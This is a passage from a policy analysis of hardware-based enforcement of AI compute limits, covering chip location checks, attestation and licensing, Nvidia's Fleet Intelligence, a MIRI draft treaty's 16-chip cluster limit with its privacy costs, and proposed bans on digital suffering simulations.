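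Network congestion can only slow a reply, so a landmark can send many signals and use the fastest reply. If a fifth of an honest chip's replies were late, and each delay were independent, the chance of ten late replies in a row would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. Repetition helps much more here than it does with workload classifiers, because a single quick reply is enough to show that the chip is within range. Repetition does not help a chip whose connection always takes a long detour, but a closer landmark might.

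Smuggling also seems common enough for failed checks to be informative. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in a forbidden country, that all of them fail the location check, and that 1% of the other 95,000 fail it too. The regulator then gets 5,950 failures, of which 84% are real violations. The proportions are invented, but the base rate of violations is far higher than for the other searches in this report.

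Most smuggled chips would probably fail a location check by never responding. Chips that have not been smuggled may also not respond, because they are broken, in storage or in a data centre kept offline for security. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks show little during shipping and warehousing, and suggests following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

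The committee's text would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a mechanism still cannot confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. The original bill, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes it, required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Under the newer wording, a chip that stops responding could be enough to require a report. This would make it harder to hide a chip by disconnecting it, but it would also put more honest customers under suspicion.

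Smugglers might also copy a chip's identity. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access could extract the chip's key, and a quick reply would then prove only that the key was nearby. They propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead, and recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together, so anyone who wanted to move one would have to move the whole group.

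A buyer in China can avoid location checks by renting chips that stay in a permitted country. The checks would be correct but wouldn't show who was using the chips. The Commerce Department issued separate rules on remote access in November 2026.

Location alone cannot reveal a forbidden computation, since a chip in the right place can still run one. The bill also covers only exports, so chips that stay in the United States would be missing from any list it produced. Rehman notes that even for exported chips, the committee's text allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of locations and users but does not require it.

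### The parts inside the chip

Delay-based location is a hardware-enabled mechanism. Most such mechanisms start with secure boot, in which a chip checks its firmware at start-up and runs it only if it has a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. The next part is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its own state that others can check. The statement typically contains the chip's identity and a hash of its firmware, which a remote inspector can compare with the hash of an approved version. Like the handshake in Nvidia's mining limiter, attestation can't show that the approved version works as intended.

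A chip could also sign its readings, such as a running count of operations, so that its owner could not alter them before a regulator saw them. A stricter design would make the chip stop or slow down unless it held a valid licence from a regulator. The licence could expire after a set period of time or amount of work. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H100, a licence for 10^21 FLOP would last one chip about 29 days. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would use a thousand such licences, so its developer could not avoid the regulator's attention without defeating the chips' security.

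The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025. Inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, a second processor would monitor the AI chip and check its work against a set of rules. In the version they examine most closely, the second processor has direct access to the data entering and leaving the AI chip. Outsiders could audit its design, and its rules could change after the sale. In principle, such a device could immediately make the checks that Shavit's inspectors would make months later.

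| Mechanism | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Rejects firmware without the maker's signature | In shipped AI chips |
| Attestation | Signs the chip's identity and firmware version | In shipped AI chips |
| Delay-based location | Limits how far away the chip can be | Tested on the H100; Nvidia offers software that uses delay |
| Tamper-proof meter | Signs a count of the chip's work | Mostly a design |
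| Expiring licence | Stops or slows a chip without permission | A design for AI chips |
| Flexible guarantee | Checks changeable rules inside a sealed enclosure | A design |

Shipped chips also differ in how they support attestation. The H100 is capable of it, but Nvidia says its location software supports attestation only on two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Voltgrid News. Petrie, a former Intel firmware writer, told AI Frontiers that adding location checks would not be much work for Nvidia. Building a sealed enclosure that a hostile government could not open would be much harder.

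### How location could lead to control

A location check, a meter and a licence can all use the same key and the same secure firmware. Once chips have both, a software update could add a basic version of each further function, although a version that could resist a skilled attacker might need new hardware.

Shortly before the bill appeared in 2025, Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up without a proper licence, but the bill left that out. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation the following year, requiring an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

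The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the clause the Center quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofence restricts what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) The clause would prevent officials from using the law to impose a kill switch on companies, but it would not stop a company from building one or Congress from requiring one later.

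In December 2025 Nvidia introduced a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that helps customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool, which a headline on Nvidia's blog called "Opt-In", could also show which country a chip was in. In October 2026 Nvidia declined to say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

Later, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, to help combat smuggling. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data centre chips.

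An optional maintenance tool thus became a compulsory enforcement tool in about a year, before Congress had passed any law. This is a mild form of mission creep, because Nvidia announced the change openly and it affects companies rather than private individuals. Expanding the tool from locating chips to detecting what they compute would need closer scrutiny. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location from server telemetry as well as signal delay, and telemetry can also show whether a chip is probably training a model.

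### The dispute over back doors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is hidden access to a device that bypasses its normal security. The regulator cited the calls in Congress for location tracking but published no evidence that the H20 had a back door. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

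Nvidia replied publicly a few days later, rejecting both kill switches and back doors and arguing that they would give hackers a way into the chips. "There is no such thing as a ‘good’ secret backdoor", the company wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

The argument is strong against remote shutdown, because anyone who stole the signing key for a kill switch might be able to disable hospitals' and banks' computers along with a smuggler's. It is much weaker against a publicly known location check that cannot stop the chip. Nvidia drew this distinction when it wrote that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware back doors. Compulsory use makes the distinction less clear, because a foreign neocloud that switches off Fleet Intelligence may no longer be able to buy Nvidia's chips.

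Supporters reply that location checks can be designed to protect privacy. The Center for AI Safety points out that a check need not read data or reveal what a chip computes, and that chip operators already collect far more information, including power use and temperature. It contrasts location checks with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read private messages. It adds that, under the bill, companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only when they had evidence of diversion or tampering.

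The reply is convincing about what a company's servers compute but less so about who holds the data, because the committee's text permits a government record and requires that unconfirmed chips be reported. Nvidia also presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify locations for government audits. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not said whether officials would receive the data at other times.

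Neither side's technical argument fully addresses China's suspicion. An outsider cannot easily tell whether firmware that reports location also does something else, and the US government has an obvious motive to add other functions. A treaty that relied on such firmware would therefore face the distrust that Cankaya's design is meant to get around.

### Gaming cards at home

The bill could reach some home computers abroad. *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*, from Tom's Hardware, says it covers high-end gaming cards as well as AI chips. CSIS says it applies to two American export-control categories, 3A090 and 4A090. Under rules from 2023, a main threshold for these categories is a score of 4,800. The score is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Most gaming cards score below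 the threshold, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 5,300. The H100, an AI chip, scores about 15,800.

Location checks would work much worse on cards in homes, because people switch their computers off, disconnect them, sell them and take them abroad. In another invented example, 10,000 of a million exported gaming cards are in a forbidden country, and none of them responds to the check. If 10% of the other 990,000 also fail to respond that month, the regulator has 109,000 unresponsive cards, and only about 9% of them are violations. The manufacturer usually would not know who owned the rest, because people had bought them from shops or from each other.

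Although a location accurate to 50 miles reveals little about a person, the reply also carries an internet address, and the chip's key stays the same for as long as someone uses the card. Someone with a log of replies could therefore track a card, and probably its owner, from one home to another. Checking every such card would come much closer to pervasive surveillance than checking data centres.

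Cryptography offers a partial remedy. Direct anonymous attestation, which security chips in ordinary PCs have supported for years, lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. A landmark could then learn that some genuine card was nearby. But this anonymity would also make smuggled cards harder to find, because a regulator needs to know which cards have not answered.

Expiring licences would affect owners even more, because a card they had paid for could stop working after a lost connection or a database error. Exempting gaming cards would avoid these problems, and Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool for data centre chips. But someone could then build a cluster from exempt cards. An RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's score, so matching 16 H100s by that measure would take about 48.

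## A treaty limit on small, unregistered clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, whatever its chips were made for. This would cover a cluster of fifty gaming cards, even if location checks exempted such cards.

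The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Cankaya's design. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), already drew on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. Rahman calls it the most restrictive proposal of its kind, so it is a good test of how far enforcement would reach into private premises.

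### What owners would have to do

The United States and China would lead the treaty organisation, and a technical body under them would keep the register and carry out inspections. Each government would have 120 days to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of all chips in covered clusters, and would update the list every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

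Many owners would also have to move their chips off their own premises. Large data centres could stay where they are, with monitoring equipment installed, but clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared, monitored facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. The move would also spare a university visits from inspectors. But a hospital that bought its own machines so that patients' data would stay in the building would lose that protection.

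The training rule applies to smaller machines than the hardware rule does. Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit the code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. By the draft's figures, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and a single H100 in about four months, so a small lab could need permission from two governments for work on a machine it did not have to register.

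### Why the limit is so low

The draft assumes that an owner could get about 10^15 operations a second out of each H100, two and a half times the working speed assumed earlier. Sixteen of them would then reach the banned level in

10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

Scher and colleagues consider that slow enough to make a forbidden run impractical on unregistered hardware. Larger clusters are faster but also easier to find:

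| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding all such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | None |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadlines roughly match the time a hidden cluster would need to break the ban, but governments may not be able to meet them. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think those below 100 could become quite difficult to find. They chose a limit of 16 chips partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce.

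### Who would have to register

Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university lab has, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). An H100 is three to ten times as fast as most consumer PC hardware, so reaching the limit would take roughly 50 to 160 ordinary machines, which is more than almost any hobbyist owns.

Small organisations are closer to the limit than the price suggests. The draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, and its definition of AI chips may include hardware made for other purposes. On a literal reading, it would apply as follows:

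| Example | H100-equivalents | Must register |
|---|---|---|
| One high-end gaming card (RTX 4090) | 0.33 | No |
| One server with eight H100s | 8 | No |
| Gaming café with 50 of those cards | 17 | Yes |
| One server with eight Blackwell chips | 18 | Yes |
| Three eight-chip H100 servers in one university building | 24 | Yes |

The draft gives three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster, and it does not require them to have the same owner. Three research groups in the same building could therefore have to register even if they had never worked together. The café is less likely to be covered, because the draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt gaming cards.

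Most failures to register a cluster would probably be innocent. Suppose the limit covers 50,000 owners, of whom ten are hiding a forbidden project and 5% of the rest have never heard of the rule. If inspectors found every unregistered cluster, about 2,500 of the owners would simply not have known about the rule, and only 0.4% would be hiding a forbidden project. A letter would be a sensible first response. Under the draft, governments should try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but as a last resort they may seize, sabotage or militarily attack clusters if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence.

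### How the limit approaches the home

A fixed limit of 16 H100-equivalents would cover more people every year because chips get cheaper. Rahman cites an estimate that computing speed per dollar grows 1.37-fold a year. At that rate, the $500,000 cluster of 2025 would cost about $142,000 in 2029, which many small firms could afford.

The limit may not stay fixed, because training methods improve too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold a year. To give the same protection, the hardware limit would have to fall just as fast. After t years it would be 16 / 3^t H100-equivalents:

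| Years | Limit in H100-equivalents | Cost of that much hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | $122,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | $30,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $7,200 |
| 4 | 0.2 | $1,750 |

After about three and a half years, the limit would be so low that a single RTX 4090 would exceed it. The limit would fall by 60% in ten months, whereas Sacramento's police took eight years to lower their electricity threshold by that much. The treaty organisation's director-general could also lower the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China agreed to keep it.

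Scher and colleagues recognize this problem. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that "it is certainly not morally desirable to do so". They propose to slow progress by restricting research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. If that worked completely, the limit could stay at 16.

The limit probably would not work completely. After corresponding with the treaty's drafters, Rahman assumes that training methods would still improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, the limit would fall to a single gaming card after about nine and a half years, and the drafters are prepared for a halt lasting decades.

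The research ban would also mean watching people instead of machines. The draft suggests interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so this would affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers. But examining their ideas and careers is more intrusive than keeping a list of serial numbers. It is also unsettled whether the US government may restrict privately created knowledge this way. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

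### Training spread over small sites

Training spread over many small sites would defeat Seferis and Fist's method and weaken the 16-chip limit. In May 2026 Rahman estimated that training spread over sites below that limit could exceed existing and proposed thresholds, with hardware costing from millions of dollars for the lowest threshold to billions for the highest. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the largest such run the paper cites, which used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the level the treaty would ban and a two-hundredth of California's threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures for the largest runs very uncertain.

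The draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters to avoid registration, so such a project would be illegal from the start. But it would be hard to notice, because an inspector at any one site would see a permitted number of chips.

### What the countermeasures would catch

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and chips that report forbidden uses, require suitable hardware.

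Most of the methods have precedents, but mainly for things that are large, rare or already declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on nuclear material and checks them on later visits. The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, in which American and Russian inspectors counted the other country's warheads and bombers. Neither involved searching for ordinary equipment that a university might order from a catalogue. For chips that report forbidden uses, Wasil and colleagues give Nvidia's mining limiter as the closest precedent, although the limiter did not report how chips were used.

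Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to a government looking for clusters of various sizes on its own territory. They rate satellites very useful for finding 10,000 chips but useless for finding 100. For a cluster of 16 chips, only four methods get the top rating: compulsory reporting, programmes that buy or store people's chips, sting operations and monitoring of the black market. The first two depend on the owner's cooperation, and the last two are police work, some of it undercover. Lowering the limit therefore brings in a different and more intrusive kind of monitoring.

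Rahman rates several measures against training that is spread over small sites. The last column below adds whom each would watch.

| Measure | Against private violators | Against governments | Whom it would watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Owners of listed chips |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low | Nobody routinely |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Owners of some further clusters |
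| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Sites already under suspicion |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Every internet customer |

**Chip registry.** Spreading a run over many sites wastes computing power, so the violator needs more chips in total, and a registry that covers most chips would make them hard to obtain unnoticed. But a registry of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents would miss sites kept below that size. To catch them, it has to list chips that people may lawfully keep at home or at work. The draft partly addresses this by asking governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. That would cover someone who bought four gaming cards but not someone who bought one.

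**Memory limit.** The current draft also adopts Rahman's suggestion to require registration of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory in total, as much as 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret 10^25 FLOP run by about half. The rule is one of the least intrusive measures because it collects no new information about anyone below the limit. Rahman says that standard AI servers fall well below it. That is true of an H100 server, which has 640 GB, but eight Blackwell chips have about 1,500 GB, and even seven exceed the limit.

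**Financial records.** Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which a bank's report of suspicious activity exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. A private company that secretly spent billions on chips would be easy to notice. But universities and ordinary firms also place million-dollar chip orders, so banks would either overlook an order of that size or report many innocent customers.

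**Whistleblowers.** More sites need more staff, any of whom might talk. The draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum. It does not promise money, because governments might see that as paying their citizens to defect. By contrast, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for tips about chip smuggling.

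The two MIRI papers disagree about how useful whistleblowers would be for exposing another country's secret projects. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful, whereas Rahman rates them low. The lower rating seems better supported, because the American rewards were for exposing companies, and a government can isolate or imprison its staff. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with employees so that an employer can't easily cut them off.

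A whistleblower programme needs no scanner, but it could become unpleasant if it covered small clusters. Wasil and colleagues include local residents among the possible informants, and the draft suggests that leaders present reporting as "a patriotic or humanitarian duty". A neighbour can notice heat, noise and deliveries but can't tell what a computer is doing, and neither could the police who raided the bitcoin mine near Birmingham. Limiting rewards to insiders with documents or direct knowledge would prevent many bad tips.

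Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, which is enough to follow up good tips but far too few to search for small clusters at random. One successful visit could still expose a whole network, because the equipment and records at one site may lead inspectors to the others.

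The American and Chinese governments would both have to approve every inspection, which is a serious gap in the procedure because either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the clause is modelled, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

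**Internet traffic.** The paper rightly advises against monitoring internet traffic. Most traffic is encrypted, so a monitor would see only how much data went where, and Rahman expects that to reveal little. Suppose a secret project uses 100 of a country's 100 million internet connections, and a test catches half of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The test would find 50 of the project's sites and flag about 100,000 innocent customers. If officials tested only 20,000 known buyers of AI chips, and all 100 sites were among them, they would still find 50 sites but flag only about 20 innocent buyers. Rahman rates the burden of traffic monitoring on other people as medium, which seems too low for a system that would record every household's connections.

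### Who would see the information

The draft protects owners in several ways. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and after a challenge inspection they could pass on only what was relevant to the treaty. The technical body would have to protect trade secrets and the identities of informants.

Another clause weakens these protections. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, including registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Both governments would use this material in verification programmes built on their intelligence services, so in most countries a list of every university's AI chips would go to two foreign intelligence services. As written, the clause would also require the body to pass China any tip about a secret Chinese project. The rule protecting informants might keep the person's name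 out of it, but the details of a tip often show who could have known them.

Military and intelligence sites could get gentler treatment, with more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. That might be necessary to get governments to sign. But small companies could then be inspected more closely than militaries, even though a secret government project is among the main violations the treaty is meant to prevent, and a military site would be an obvious place to hide one.

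### Raising or lowering the limit

If the limit were 100 H100-equivalents instead of 16, far fewer universities and small firms would have to register, but a hidden cluster just below the limit could complete a forbidden run in about four months. Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possible future limit. At the speed they assume, a forbidden run on a cluster just below that limit would take four years, but anyone with four Blackwell chips or about two dozen gaming cards would have to register.

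Much of this conflict comes from the low training threshold. If a violator should need at least two years to reach a banned total of F operations, the hardware limit in H100-equivalents is

n = F / (10^15 × 6.3 × 10^7).

This gives 16 for 10^24 FLOP and about 1,600 for California's 10^26, which would exempt nearly every university lab and small firm. A treaty with the higher threshold could concentrate on data centres, where verification is most promising. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that verification there could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

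But starting a hundred times higher would only postpone the problem. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 1,600 to 16 in about four years. At the slower rate that Rahman assumes under a research ban, the same fall would take about eleven years. The higher limit would also permit training that Scher and colleagues already consider too dangerous. People who think only the very largest runs are dangerous have good reason to prefer the higher limit, while those who share MIRI's fears will want the lower one.

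Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the treaty's monitoring powers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance. The first reply is serious for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it justifies only monitoring that would help prevent it. Existing surveillance is a poor reason to add more. Their proposed safeguards, such as narrow legal powers and control by several governments, would be more reassuring if the director-general could not lower the hardware limit without first getting approval.

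## Suffering simulations on private computers

A ban on suffering simulations could reach further into private premises than the draft treaty's limit on small clusters, because nobody knows how little hardware such a simulation would need. No government appears to have proposed such a ban. The American and British bills that Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* respond to fears that powerful systems will escape human control, not that people will hurt them. But philosophers have worried about digital suffering for years, and some have concluded that preventing it would require monitoring private computers.

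### Harm inside a program

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does within its own processing. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of an AI that contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. This could happen without anyone intending it, because an AI that predicts how people will behave might build models of them detailed enough to be people themselves. The AI might delete such a model once it finished the prediction. Mundane tasks could also lead to such models, since even following the instructions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant.

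The user would see only the answer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) therefore suggest that protective rules may have to cover harm "entirely within the private thought of AIs". They offer all their propositions tentatively, for discussion.

If people can one day run conscious programs on their own machines, such as copies of human or animal brains, a few people will probably torture those programs for pleasure. Some people already enjoy putting chatbot characters through gory or frightening scenes. That may harm nobody today, but it suggests that some owners would do the same to a program that could feel it. They might also be able to cause worse pain than any animal can feel, or copy the victim. Bostrom and Shulman want something like child protection services for digital minds, because an owner could imprison, mistreat or murder them without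 anyone outside the computer noticing.

### The case for a ban and the doubts

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody can calculate the risk without a good theory of consciousness, or an account of suffering that applies to any kind of hardware, and that it is unethical to take an incalculable risk of enormous, irreversible harm. He also warns that companies could profit from making a system suffer, because a system that cannot switch off its own distress might learn faster.

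In a Sentience Institute survey, 69% of respondents supported a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AI. A narrower ban could cover only suffering and still allow happy digital minds. Few people would oppose that, but it would be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to determine whether a program felt anything and, if so, what. Either ban could also encourage secrecy, because a researcher who suspected that a program had become conscious would have a reason to hide it instead of asking for help.

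A ban on research would be partly enforceable without surveillance, since most researchers publish their work and apply for grants. It would not stop someone at home from running an existing program.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), whose title uses Metzinger's term for artificial consciousness, says the argument is unsound and rests on a category error. The best-known reason for doubting that programs can suffer comes from the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that someone could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for arranging the symbols, without understanding the language, and that a computer does no more than this. On this view, simulating pain hurts nobody, just as simulating a rainstorm gets nobody wet.

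Bostrom and Shulman reject Searle's view. They believe that the right computation would be conscious on any suitable hardware, including a sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain. An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers supports them. In his thought experiment, surgeons gradually replace your neurons with chips that do exactly the same job while you look at a red apple. If the finished chip brain had a very different experience, such as seeing green, there would have to be two stages of the replacement that differed in a tenth of the brain or less but produced noticeably different experiences. By switching between those stages, the surgeons could make the colour you see change back and forth. But you would insist that nothing had changed, because your brain functions identically at both stages. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice such a change.

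This is a fairly strong argument about exact functional copies of brains, though a determined sceptic can accept that the person wouldn't notice and still reject the argument. It supports few conclusions about a program organised differently from a brain, such as a chatbot.

### No agreed sign of suffering

Researchers could build a classifier for AI training because they knew which of their test jobs were training. Nobody can put together a similar collection of programs known to suffer, so nobody could measure the false positive rate or precision of a suffering detector, however well it seemed to work. Even an investigation might not settle whether a flag was correct, whereas the police in Sacramento could look for cannabis plants.

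The main theories of consciousness differ on whether an accurate simulation of a human brain in pain, running on ordinary chips, would be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious of information that it makes available to many of its parts at once, so the simulation would probably qualify. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on physical cause and effect in the hardware, and the theory's leading supporters conclude that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whatever it runs. An inspector who accepted this theory would have to examine the chips instead of the code. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory because it would allow a system to have any level of consciousness regardless of its psychological abilities. A law against suffering simulations would have to rely on some theory of consciousness, and the choice of theory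 could determine who went to prison.

Behaviour is not a reliable sign of suffering either. Bostrom and Shulman describe a learning program that controls a virtual animal and receives a penalty whenever certain sensors fire. Existing methods could teach it to protect an injured limb, look for virtual painkillers and plan ahead to avoid injury, all behaviours that scientists use to identify pain in animals. If these are evidence of suffering, the same program might also suffer while solving mathematical problems, when it has no limb to protect. A contented digital actor, meanwhile, could play a character in agony. Software that searched home computers for descriptions of torment would mostly find horror stories and games.

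Metzinger lists four conditions that any suffering system must meet. It must be conscious, have a conscious model of itself, experience some of its own states as bad, and be unable to recognise that experience as a product of its own processing. A developer could prevent suffering by blocking any one of these, so the list could in principle help to show that a program involves no suffering. But nobody knows how to find a conscious self-model in computer code. Metzinger also acknowledges that a precise understanding of suffering would help malevolent people to create it.

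### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of suffering, mathematics would limit what a test could do. According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no procedure can determine for every program whether its results have a given property, unless every program's results have it or no program's do. Suffering probably depends on how a program works as well as on its results, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but a similar argument does.

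Suppose someone has a suffering simulation, S, and a perfect test for whether a program will ever cause suffering. For any equation that uses only whole numbers, addition and multiplication, such as x³ + y³ + z³ = 42, they could write a program that tries one set of whole numbers after another and runs S only if it finds a solution. The search itself presumably causes no suffering, so the program will cause suffering if and only if the equation has a solution. The test would therefore reveal which equations have solutions. But in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can do this for every equation, so the test cannot exist.

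The proof rules out only a test that is always right about every possible program, however long the program runs. An inspector could still recognise a known program, count a machine's operations or watch what a program does in a day. A law could also require developers to prove that a program is harmless before anyone runs it.

A test can also avoid the problem by sometimes giving no verdict. Arbital describes a "nonperson predicate", which has two possible outputs, "definitely not a person" and "don't know". It must never clear a program that contains a person, but it may fail to clear harmless ones. A test that always returned "don't know" would meet this requirement but be useless. A good one might clear word processors and video players, but it would be harder to apply to advanced AI, where the question matters most. Even a simulation of gravity could in theory contain an arrangement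 of planets and stars that worked as a computer and ran a person. If 1% of 100 million home computers ran something the test could not clear, inspectors would still have a million computers to examine.

Testing a program by watching it run can also cause harm, because any suffering mind it contains will suffer during the test. One commenter on Arbital adds that a sophisticated analysis could accidentally create such a mind even without running the program directly.

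Rice's theorem is a smaller obstacle than ignorance about suffering, because inspectors often find useful evidence without a perfect test, but they have to know what they are looking for.

### How much computing a mind might need

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The most influential one counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, each with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 connections, and a signal crosses each connection between once a second and once every ten seconds on average. If modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is between

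10^11 × 10^3 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP a second

and

10^11 × 10^4 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP a second.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. At 10^15 FLOP per second, 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would run one such mind for about 317 years. The table compares this with other estimates and shows how fast the mind would run on a gaming card that sustains 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

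| FLOP a second for one mind | How long 10^25 FLOP would last | Speed on one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 31,700 years | 5 times real time |
| 10^15 | 317 years | 1/20 of real time |
| 10^17 | 3.2 years | 1/2,000 of real time |
| 10^21 | 2.8 hours | 1/20,000,000 of real time |

Size limits would therefore catch almost nothing unless the highest estimates are right. If a mind takes 10^15 FLOP per second, a server with eight H100s, which the draft treaty would not require anyone to register, could run three at full speed. The existing thresholds also count only training, and a mind copied from a brain scan might need none. A limit on all computing would have to be low enough to cover every gamer, because one hour of such a mind's experience takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which the gaming card can do in 20 hours.

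These figures are very uncertain, as Carlsmith stresses. They concern the ability to perform tasks, not consciousness, and a mind far less capable than a human's may still be able to suffer.

Memory might be a tighter constraint than arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes, the memory of 125,000 H100s, to store the strengths of all its connections. A limit on memory could catch a simulation that stored them, but Izhikevich used far less memory by recalculating the connections at every step.

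Copies of human brains also seemed a long way off when Carlsmith was writing. Scientists had mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, by 1986, but nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

### Controlling scans, files and hosts

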